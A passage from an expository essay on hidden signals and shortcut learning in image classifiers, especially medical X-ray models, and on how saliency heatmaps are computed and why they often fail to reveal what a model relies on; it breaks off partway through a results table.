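Researchers still dispute what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units, so the features interfere with one another. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature. So a faint change that alters a model's output doesn't prove that the model was relying on a real pattern in the picture.

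People may also be more sensitive to these patterns than the word "imperceptible" suggests. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people images that had fooled classifiers and asked which label a machine would give. People can do this well above chance for most such images, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. But many of the images were bold abstract patterns, so the result is mostly about guessing a machine's categories, not seeing tiny changes. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) tested small changes more directly. People saw two altered versions of one photograph and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when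 no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. An effect that small shows up only over many answers, so it is little help to a reviewer making a single judgment about one alert.

### Patterns that people have not learned to see

Doctors have looked into living eyes since the mid-nineteenth century, but they did not think the retina showed a patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks estimated age to within about three and a half years on average. For sex, they reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups, which means a 97% chance of giving a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman.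 Guessing would give 50%.

Other groups have also trained models to predict sex from retinal photographs, though usually with less accuracy. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a model without writing any code. It was right for 86.5 per cent of photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and for 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It was also right for 77.0 per cent of 714 photographs that the researchers had set aside as too poor to grade. Illness seems to disturb whatever pattern these models use. At Moorfields, accuracy fell from 85.4 to 69.4 per cent when there was disease at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an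 AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed population of patients.

People can measure part of it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same researchers, who combined measurements of the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the colour around it. Women's discs, for example, were more oval on average. Together, the measurements gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. This is well below 0.97, but the two figures come from very different groups of people.

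Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested whether the network told women from men by a patchwork among the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Women might have such a patchwork because each cell in a woman's body normally switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network had been responding to the patchwork, it should have classed them as male, but it classed 33 of 36 as female. Dieck and colleagues then settled on the angles between blood vessels as one cue, but people who learned that cue from an online tutorial averaged only 54 per cent accuracy, compared with the network's 82.9 per cent.

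Hand X-rays allow a more direct comparison with experts. In *Beyond Human Perception* (Yune, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a network predicted sex correctly for 95.9 per cent of 1,531 hand X-rays. Two radiologists scored 58 and 46 per cent on 50 of them. The researchers had picked 50 that the network got right with complete confidence, which exaggerates the gap between the network and the radiologists. But guessing on 50 X-rays usually gives a score between 36 and 64 per cent, so neither radiologist did detectably better than guessing.

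In all these studies, the researchers could use patients' records to check whether a prediction was true, even without seeing the pattern behind it. But they could not tell from the records what the pattern was.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Race is more surprising to find in an X-ray than sex, because it is a social category with no agreed sign in the skeleton or lungs. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including tests on collections the networks had not trained on. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

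The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses with 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. The researchers also capped the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density, and the networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95.

The researchers then degraded the images. Shrinking them to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks still performed well on images put through a high-pass filter, which keeps fine texture and removes broad shapes, even when the researchers and their radiologist colleagues could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays.

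The information was also spread across the image. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, divided each chest X-ray into nine blocks. Removing any one block left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. With one block alone, it was 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle and between 0.60 and 0.75 at the bottom. The preprint describes a single block as nearly as good as the whole image in most cases, which is fair for the top row but generous for the rest. Still, a reviewer could not check a pattern spread this widely by looking at one boxed region.

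Gichoya and colleagues say that experts are generally not thought able to recognise race in X-rays, but they report no test of experts. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race. From the internal numbers of a chest X-ray model, Yang and colleagues could predict sex with an AUC of 0.92 and identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. They deliberately gave the radiologists no practice, so the test shows that the radiologists had not learned to recognise race in X-rays, but not whether they could learn to.

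Later work suggests that at least some of the signal has little to do with bodies. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that a model can identify race from a brightness histogram, which counts how many pixels have each level of brightness and ignores where they are, and that the view from which staff take the X-ray contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, attributes race prediction largely to "non-biological confounders", meaning circumstances that happen to differ between groups. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI models using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well across hospitals, but predicted race poorly and depended on such circumstances to do it.

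Gichoya and colleagues had already found that their networks still predicted race when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so differences between hospitals or equipment can't fully explain the predictions. But the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they trained on a collection in which diseases were equally common in every group, which suggests that confounders also play a part. It is still unclear what the networks respond to.

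A network that can predict race also does not necessarily use it to detect disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease, froze its weights and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network contained information about race, but its disease score might not have depended on that information. Testing this would mean changing the racial signal in an X-ray, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the disease score changed. Nobody can do that cleanly because nobody can isolate the signal. Yang and colleagues found that their model's rate of missed disease differed more between racial groups than the radiologists' did. Reliance on race is one of several possible explanations.

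If a model secretly misclassified all Black patients, a radiologist who reread the X-rays could catch many of the missed diseases one at a time. Without the patients' records, though, the radiologist would probably not notice that the missed diseases were all in Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues warn that in such a case "radiologists would not be able to tell using the same data", which is right about the pattern but too pessimistic about the individual errors.

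Signals that people don't notice can also be valid. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt, which helped explain racial differences in pain that doctors had been unable to account for. If the networks detected real damage that the usual grading overlooks, their predictions had a sound basis.

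### Plain features that nobody suspected

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. Neither habit should be visible in a knee, but the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks could also identify the clinic that had taken an X-ray, and eating habits differ between places. Suppose 70 per cent of the patients at one clinic drink beer and 40 per cent at another of the same size. A network that labels everyone at the first clinic a drinker and everyone at the second an abstainer will be right 65 per cent of the time without any information about the patient's diet.

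*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as the use of correlations that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection to the task. Some shortcuts are faint, like the texture left by a particular scanner, but many are easy to see.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, an older type of image classifier that did well at recognising horses in a standard test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, until a psychologist found that it was responding to the questioner's posture.) About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag from the same source, in small print near the bottom. The classifier stopped reporting a horse when the researchers removed the tag from such a picture, and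 reported one when they pasted the tag on to a picture of a sports car. The tag was legible, but people checking whether a picture shows a horse have no reason to read the small print.

COVID-19 detectors failed in a similar way, with more serious consequences. Early in the pandemic, researchers assembled training data quickly, often taking X-rays of infected patients from one group of hospitals and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A detector could then use any difference between the hospitals' images to tell the two groups of patients apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that detectors trained on such data were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. The detectors had used cues such as text at the edges of the image and the letters that technicians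 place beside a patient to mark left and right. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* points out that researchers had already found pneumonia models predicting the disease by recognising where the X-ray came from.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cases in which diagnostic models relied on the make of an MRI scanner, surgical ink on skin, and chest drains. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain will often be right, but about patients whom doctors are already treating.

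Larger and newer models have the problem too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that takes both images and text and sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, which show that a doctor has already suspected something. A reviewer who checked the model's reports on hospital patients would find many of them true, but would learn little about how it would perform on people who came in for a routine check. According to *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), such models can even give the same answer after the diseased area is removed from the picture, which means the answer can't have depended on the lesion alone.

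A sharp fall in performance at a new hospital often means the detector relied on a shortcut, but it can also result from a shift in the detector's scores. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at others. One network detected 42.4 per cent of cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, at the first hospital but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford Hospital. It still tended to give X-rays with oedema higher scores than X-rays without it, with an AUC above 0.82. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold *t*, so a new threshold would have recovered many of the lost cases. A detector that had relied on the first hospital's markings would have needed retraining. A reviewer at Stanford would have had trouble noticing either problem or telling them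 apart, because the network had almost stopped raising alerts.

### Traits read from faces

Claims about hidden signals are most contentious when the picture is of a face. In *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, Goldenfein (2019) lists systems said to infer sexuality, criminal tendencies, political position and IQ. As early as the 1870s, Francis Galton overlaid photographs of convicts to bring out the typical criminal face, but he found that the supposed criminal features disappeared and left what he called the "common humanity". Goldenfein reports that some researchers now argue that only computation can extract all the information in a face.

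The most widely discussed case is *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. They reported that a network could use photographs from a dating site to tell gay men from straight men with 81 per cent accuracy, and gay women from straight women with 71 per cent, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. They suggested that the network had picked up differences in facial structure that arise before birth. If so, it was using a pattern that people had not learned to see.

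Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov proposed a simpler explanation in an essay the same year, *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed on average in how often they wore glasses, make-up or a beard. For pairs of women, the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about such habits, identified which one was gay about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the network. They also argued that the groups tend to hold the camera at different heights, and a photograph taken from below makes the jaw look larger and the forehead smaller. Camera angle could therefore explain part of the difference that Wang and Kosinski attributed to face shape.

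The survey shows that grooming and similar habits could account for nearly all of the result for women. The essay does not show this for the 81 per cent reported for men. The essay also does not prove that the network used grooming or camera angle, which would require a test on photographs with the glasses, make-up and angle held constant. But the burden of proof is on the people who claim a biological signal, and they had not ruled out ordinary causes that anyone can see. The cause also affects how reliable the detector is, because beards are a matter of fashion, and a detector that depends on them could stop working within a few years or in another country.

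### Two detectors with the same record

The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag recognized horses about as well as a neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with, even though the network responded mainly to the horse and its rider. One can easily construct a case in which two such detectors score exactly the same.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pictures. Fifty of them show a horse, and the same fifty, and no others, carry the tag. Detector *A* gives a score of 0.95 to any picture with the outline of a horse and 0.05 to every other picture. Detector *B* gives 0.95 to any picture with the tag and 0.05 to every other picture. Then for every picture *x* in the test set,

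*A*(*x*) = *B*(*x*)

The detectors all have no false alarms, no misses and 100 per cent precision. Their scores also match one for one, so no statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish them. A reviewer could check all 1,000 pictures, correctly confirm every report and still not know which detector had produced the reports.

A test set can have this flaw by accident. Suppose one horse picture in a hundred lacks the tag, and the tag never appears without a horse. The probability that a test with 50 randomly chosen horse pictures includes no untagged ones is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 500 horse pictures, it falls below 1 per cent. But a larger test helps only if it includes untagged horse pictures, and it will include none if all its pictures come from a website that tags every horse.

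*A* and *B* give different outputs only when an image contains the horse or the tag but not both. If someone paints out the tag on a picture of a horse, *A* still gives 0.95 and *B* drops to 0.05. If someone adds the tag to a picture of a car, *A* gives 0.05 and *B* gives 0.95. Either edit takes a minute, but people will only think to try it if they suspect that the tag matters.

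## How heatmaps are computed and what they show

A heatmap, or saliency map, is meant to reveal a cue like the horse classifier's copyright tag before anybody suspects it. It scores each part of an image for its supposed importance to the model's output and overlays the scores as colours, often with red for the highest. If the red falls on the tag instead of the horse, a person can see that something is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag this way, and their discovery is still one of the best arguments for using heatmaps.

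Programmers can calculate the scores in dozens of ways, which often produce different heatmaps for the same image and model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of these differences to mathematical choices hidden inside the methods. A person has to know which calculation produced a red patch to know what the patch means.

### Gradients

Write *S*(*x*) for the score that a network gives an image *x* for one label, such as "firearm", and *x*ᵢ for one of the numbers in the image. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient:

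*g*ᵢ = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ

Some heatmaps are computed from the rate at which the network's score would rise if one colour value in the image increased by a very small amount and all the others stayed the same. A high-definition frame has about 6.2 million of these values, three for each pixel, and one pass backwards through the network's arithmetic gives the rates for all of them.

Because it concerns only tiny changes, the gradient can miss something that the score depends on entirely. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives an example with a single input:

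*F*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

*F* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *F* would drop to 0 if *x* did. Similarly, a network whose score for "gun" is already near its maximum may have almost no gradient at the pixels that show the gun.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy called integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The software starts from a baseline image *x*′, often a black one, and gradually fades in the real picture. It averages the gradient over the whole fade and multiplies the result by how far each number has moved:

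IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path to *x* = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient, 0.5, multiplied by 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. The values for an image always add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so each value is a share of the difference in score between that image and a black one.

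A pixel that equals the baseline always gets a value of zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, the blackest parts of a black pistol would therefore not be highlighted, even if the network recognised guns by their black colour. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) adds that following a single path from the baseline to the picture can create artefacts in the map.

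Other versions mostly change how the map looks. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, which makes the maps crisp and attractive.

### A heatmap with four cells

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works near the other end of the network. The last layers of many image networks produce feature maps, small grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place. One of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained turns an X-ray 320 pixels wide into 1,024 such maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM gives each map *A*ₖ a weight *α*ₖ, the average gradient of the score over that map's cells, and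 then computes

*L* = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

for every cell. Finally it stretches the small grid over the image, which is why the result looks like a soft cloud.

Many of these networks finish with a very simple step. They average each feature map, multiply each average by a learned weight and add up the results, plus a constant. Suppose there are only two maps, each 2 by 2, and the constant is zero. With a semicolon between the rows, let

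*A*₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and *A*₂ = [0, 0; 0, 2]

and let the weights be +1 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The same weights can also combine the maps before any averaging. This gives the class activation map

*M* = *A*₁ − *A*₂ = [4, 0; 0, −2]

whose average is (4 + 0 + 0 − 2)/4, or 0.5 again. The two results have to agree, because it makes no difference whether the network averages first and adds afterwards or the other way round. For any network that ends like this, Chapagai and colleagues point out, the class activation map adds up to the score (apart from the constant and a fixed multiple), so it is a rearrangement of the score and not independent evidence for it. An itemised restaurant bill has the same relation to its total. The items can't confirm that the total is right, though they may reveal somebody else's lobster.

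In the example, Grad-CAM divides *M* by four and drops the negative cell, leaving [1, 0; 0, 0]. The viewer sees one hot corner and no sign of the evidence against the label in the opposite corner. Software also usually rescales the colours so that the hottest cell is red. With this rescaling, the viewer would have seen the same picture if *A*₁ had been [0.4, 0; 0, 0], even though the score would have been 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

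### Covering parts of the picture

Someone who can run the software can use occlusion, which means covering part of the image and running the software again, without looking inside it. A region's value is the fall in the score when that region is covered. Suppose, for illustration, that in the Kenwood alert the gun score was 0.9 for the original frame, 0.3 with the bag painted out, 0.2 with the hand painted out and 0.1 with both painted out. Occlusion gives 0.6 for the bag and 0.7 for the hand. These add up to 1.3, more than the original score of 0.9, because the software in this example responds mainly to the two together.

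SHAP divides the credit so that it adds up. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which imagines the *n* regions appearing one at a time and averages over every possible order:

*φ*ⱼ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*S*(earlier regions and *j*) − *S*(earlier regions)]

If the bag appears first, it adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and if it appears second, it adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so its value is the average, 0.35. The hand's value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full frame and the frame with neither. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so the software normally runs only a sample of them or uses a shortcut.

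LIME makes many copies of the image with random regions blanked out, then fits a simple formula to their scores that adds one weight for each visible region. If the four versions of the Kenwood frame count equally, LIME's weights are also 0.35 and 0.45. But the formula predicts a score of 0.775 for the original frame instead of 0.9, because adding separate weights can't account for the bag raising the score more when the hand is visible.

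| Method | What the number for a place means |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Rate of change of the score for a tiny change there |
| Integrated gradients | Its share of the difference between this picture's score and the baseline's |
| Grad-CAM | Evidence for the label in the last feature maps, without the evidence against |
| Occlusion | Fall in the score when only that region is covered |
| SHAP | Average rise in the score when that region appears |
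| LIME | The region's weight in a simple formula fitted to altered copies |

These heatmap values are not the probability that a gun or a tumour is at that place, though people can easily read a red patch that way. Results from occlusion, SHAP and LIME also depend on what replaces the hidden parts of the image. A grey square is unusual in an X-ray, so the network's score may fall because of the square itself rather than what it hides.

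### Faithful and plausible heatmaps

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. It can be one without the other, as with the two detectors that had identical records, one of which responded to horses and the other to tags. For the tag detector, a faithful heatmap would be centred on the tag and look absurd, and a person would more readily accept a false one centred on the horse.

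Researchers often grade heatmaps by comparing them with outlines drawn by experts. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, describe this as the main measure of accuracy in most studies. They explain that it isn't enough, because the outlines show what is in the patient, while a heatmap is supposed to show how the model reached its decision. If a heatmap misses the lesion, either the map misrepresents the network or the network responded to something else. A good match is just as ambiguous. The researchers had expert outlines for only five of their 1,371 muscle images, so they added breast ultrasound images, a deletion test and the opinions of seven radiologists. They still found that the maps weren't always specific in the anatomy they picked out.

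A deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The researcher covers the hottest parts of the image first and checks how fast the score falls. But the partly covered images are unlike the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) doubt that trying to explain black-box networks makes sense at all. They argue that if a simple second model matched a network completely, the network would never have been a black box. An explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it, and is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Their argument works well against LIME,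 whose formula is slightly wrong even for the original image. It works less well against the gradient or the class activation map, which are exact but incomplete facts about the network. Incomplete facts can still mislead, as the identical pictures for scores of 0.5 and −0.4 show, but displaying the missing numbers would fix this.

### A place is not a property

Suppose a perfectly faithful heatmap of the Kenwood frame had shown red over Taki Allen's hand. Investigators could have ruled out anything on the pavement as the cause of the alert, but not any of the explanations that people have offered, because the glint of the foil, the colours of the bag and the angle of the fingers were all in the red area.

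The gap is wider when people can't see the property at all. A heatmap for one of the networks that predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays could colour the upper lungs, but a radiologist who looked there would see ribs and lungs, not the pattern the network used. The map might even lead the radiologist to think the network was responding to the ribs, since those are what a person notices there.

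### Tests with scrambled networks

A method that explains a network should give a different map when the network is different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

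Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed a good deal when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were mixed. The signs of their values were scrambled almost at once, but people could still make out a small bird in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so parts of the original image remain visible in the map.

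Sundararajan and Taly (2018) had already objected to an earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Their note traced that paper's result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The researchers had ignored the signs of the values in the maps, and they had counted the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical picture in their set of handwritten digits. Black pixels get zero from any network, so the two maps were bound to agree there. With the signs restored, the correlation between the maps fell to zero. Without the signs but counting only the other pixels, it fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers. This defends the method's numerical values better than it defends the pictures made from them, which are what reviewers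 look at. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim that the maps were trustworthy, and they agreed that careless displays lose information.

Another objection concerns the choice of images. In a picture with one object in the middle, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so similar maps from trained and untrained networks prove little. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built tasks that avoid this problem, such as labeling pairs of side-by-side photographs (an espresso and a baboon, say) when only one photograph determined the label. For these pairs, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so the method passed. They concluded that the test may be too easy to pass to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

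Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized these checks further in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped develop a rival heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation. They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two sets of noise never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive the scrambling of the later layers. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the map should still leave the lake unhighlighted. In deletion tests, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

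These replies show that the test can't rank methods. They don't fully answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, because once all the layers are random, no trained early layers remain to preserve the map. Yona and Greenfeld's result shows that the method's maps do depend on the network, but on an ordinary picture with one central object, a viewer may be unable to tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Later, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to scrambling, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors.

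### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

It is harder for a heatmap to reveal a tag nobody suspected than to change when the model's weights change. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands (used to estimate a child's bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To create shortcuts deliberately, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. They then compared four kinds of heatmap, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

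When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps marked the tag. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. An engineer who already suspects the tag can therefore use a heatmap to confirm that suspicion. But an engineer who doesn't suspect it may look only at images without the tag, where a heatmap can't highlight it. The faulty model's maps for such images did differ from a normal model's, mostly quite strongly, but this is little help to someone who has only the faulty model, and the difference doesn't point to a tag.

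The maps also marked the tag for models that did not use it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the normal one. An engineer who took the red patch as proof of a fault would have been slightly more likely to reject the normal model than the faulty one. This may be because a tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, which affect many gradients whether or not they matter to the answer.

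All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur is a property of a region, not an object in it, so even an ideal map with the whole background in red would show where the model had responded but not whether it had responded to the grass, the colour or the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and it offers a way to compare very different methods on that task. That would matter to someone building an automatic check, but a reviewer also needs a sign in the map that a person will notice and understand.

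### A limit on what the numbers can mean

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people cannot safely infer from a high value that the score depends on that part of the image, or from a zero that it doesn't, though they commonly do both. The proof covers a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the values add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Linearity means that if a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have on its own. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the family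 of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight segments that behave in any way near the image. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition.

A case with one pixel shows why the values can fail. Let its brightness run from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.8. Three networks all give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the actual value. Around 0.8, the first network's score is flat, the second's is rising and the third's is falling. Completeness forces the method to give all three the same value, 0.6, so a person who wants to know what would happen if the pixel became a little brighter learns nothing from it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any value and any behaviour near the image. It follows that for any rule a person might use to tell two behaviours apart from the value alone,

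specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each term is the rule's worst result over all the possible models. Guessing at random does equally well.

This result concerns the worst case, and people don't choose networks to be as misleading as possible. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. On tabular data, such as credit records, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, while integrated gradients and SHAP seldom did. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. But the researchers tested single pixels, which people rarely care about, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the broad patches that people look at in a heatmap.

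The theorem also doesn't apply to some methods. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, since it measures their effect, and the proof doesn't cover Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM isn't complete. For larger changes, the recommended alternative is to make the change and rerun the model many times, which requires someone to specify beforehand what to test, such as a watermark. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose score can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, and would take a little over three minutes at 100 runs a second.

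*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms push methods towards similar results. Agreement between two heatmaps is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since it may only reflect a shared assumption.

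### Heatmaps and errors in chest X-rays

The hope in hospitals is that a wrong report will come with a strange heatmap. Most early research addressed the simpler question of whether heatmaps point to the right place. A 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues found that the maps located findings in chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did, and other studies found maps that failed tests of repeatability, as Chapagai and colleagues recount. Their own study, from November 2026, tested whether heatmaps reveal individual errors when a model is used in a new hospital.

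The test used a convolutional network, the type with the simple averaging step, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and has no such step. Both were trained on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. They were tested on 25,554 X-rays from that centre, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, with up to 12 possible findings for each X-ray and 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch.

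The heatmaps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between findings. At the training hospital, the convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart, which is a large target, 96 per cent of the time, but in Hanoi it hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5 per cent of the time.

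To test the maps as a warning of errors, Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that worked without knowing the right answer. They chose

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest region fills half the image and holds 80 per cent of the heat, *E* is 1.6. This value was typical of the convolutional network's reports, whether right or wrong. A false alarm for fluid in the lungs normally comes from something in the lungs that resembles fluid.

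The table gives the chance that a correct report from the convolutional network scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and the threshold. The last row shows the result of adding *E* to a warning system that already used confidence and the model's consistency on mirrored images.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
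| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
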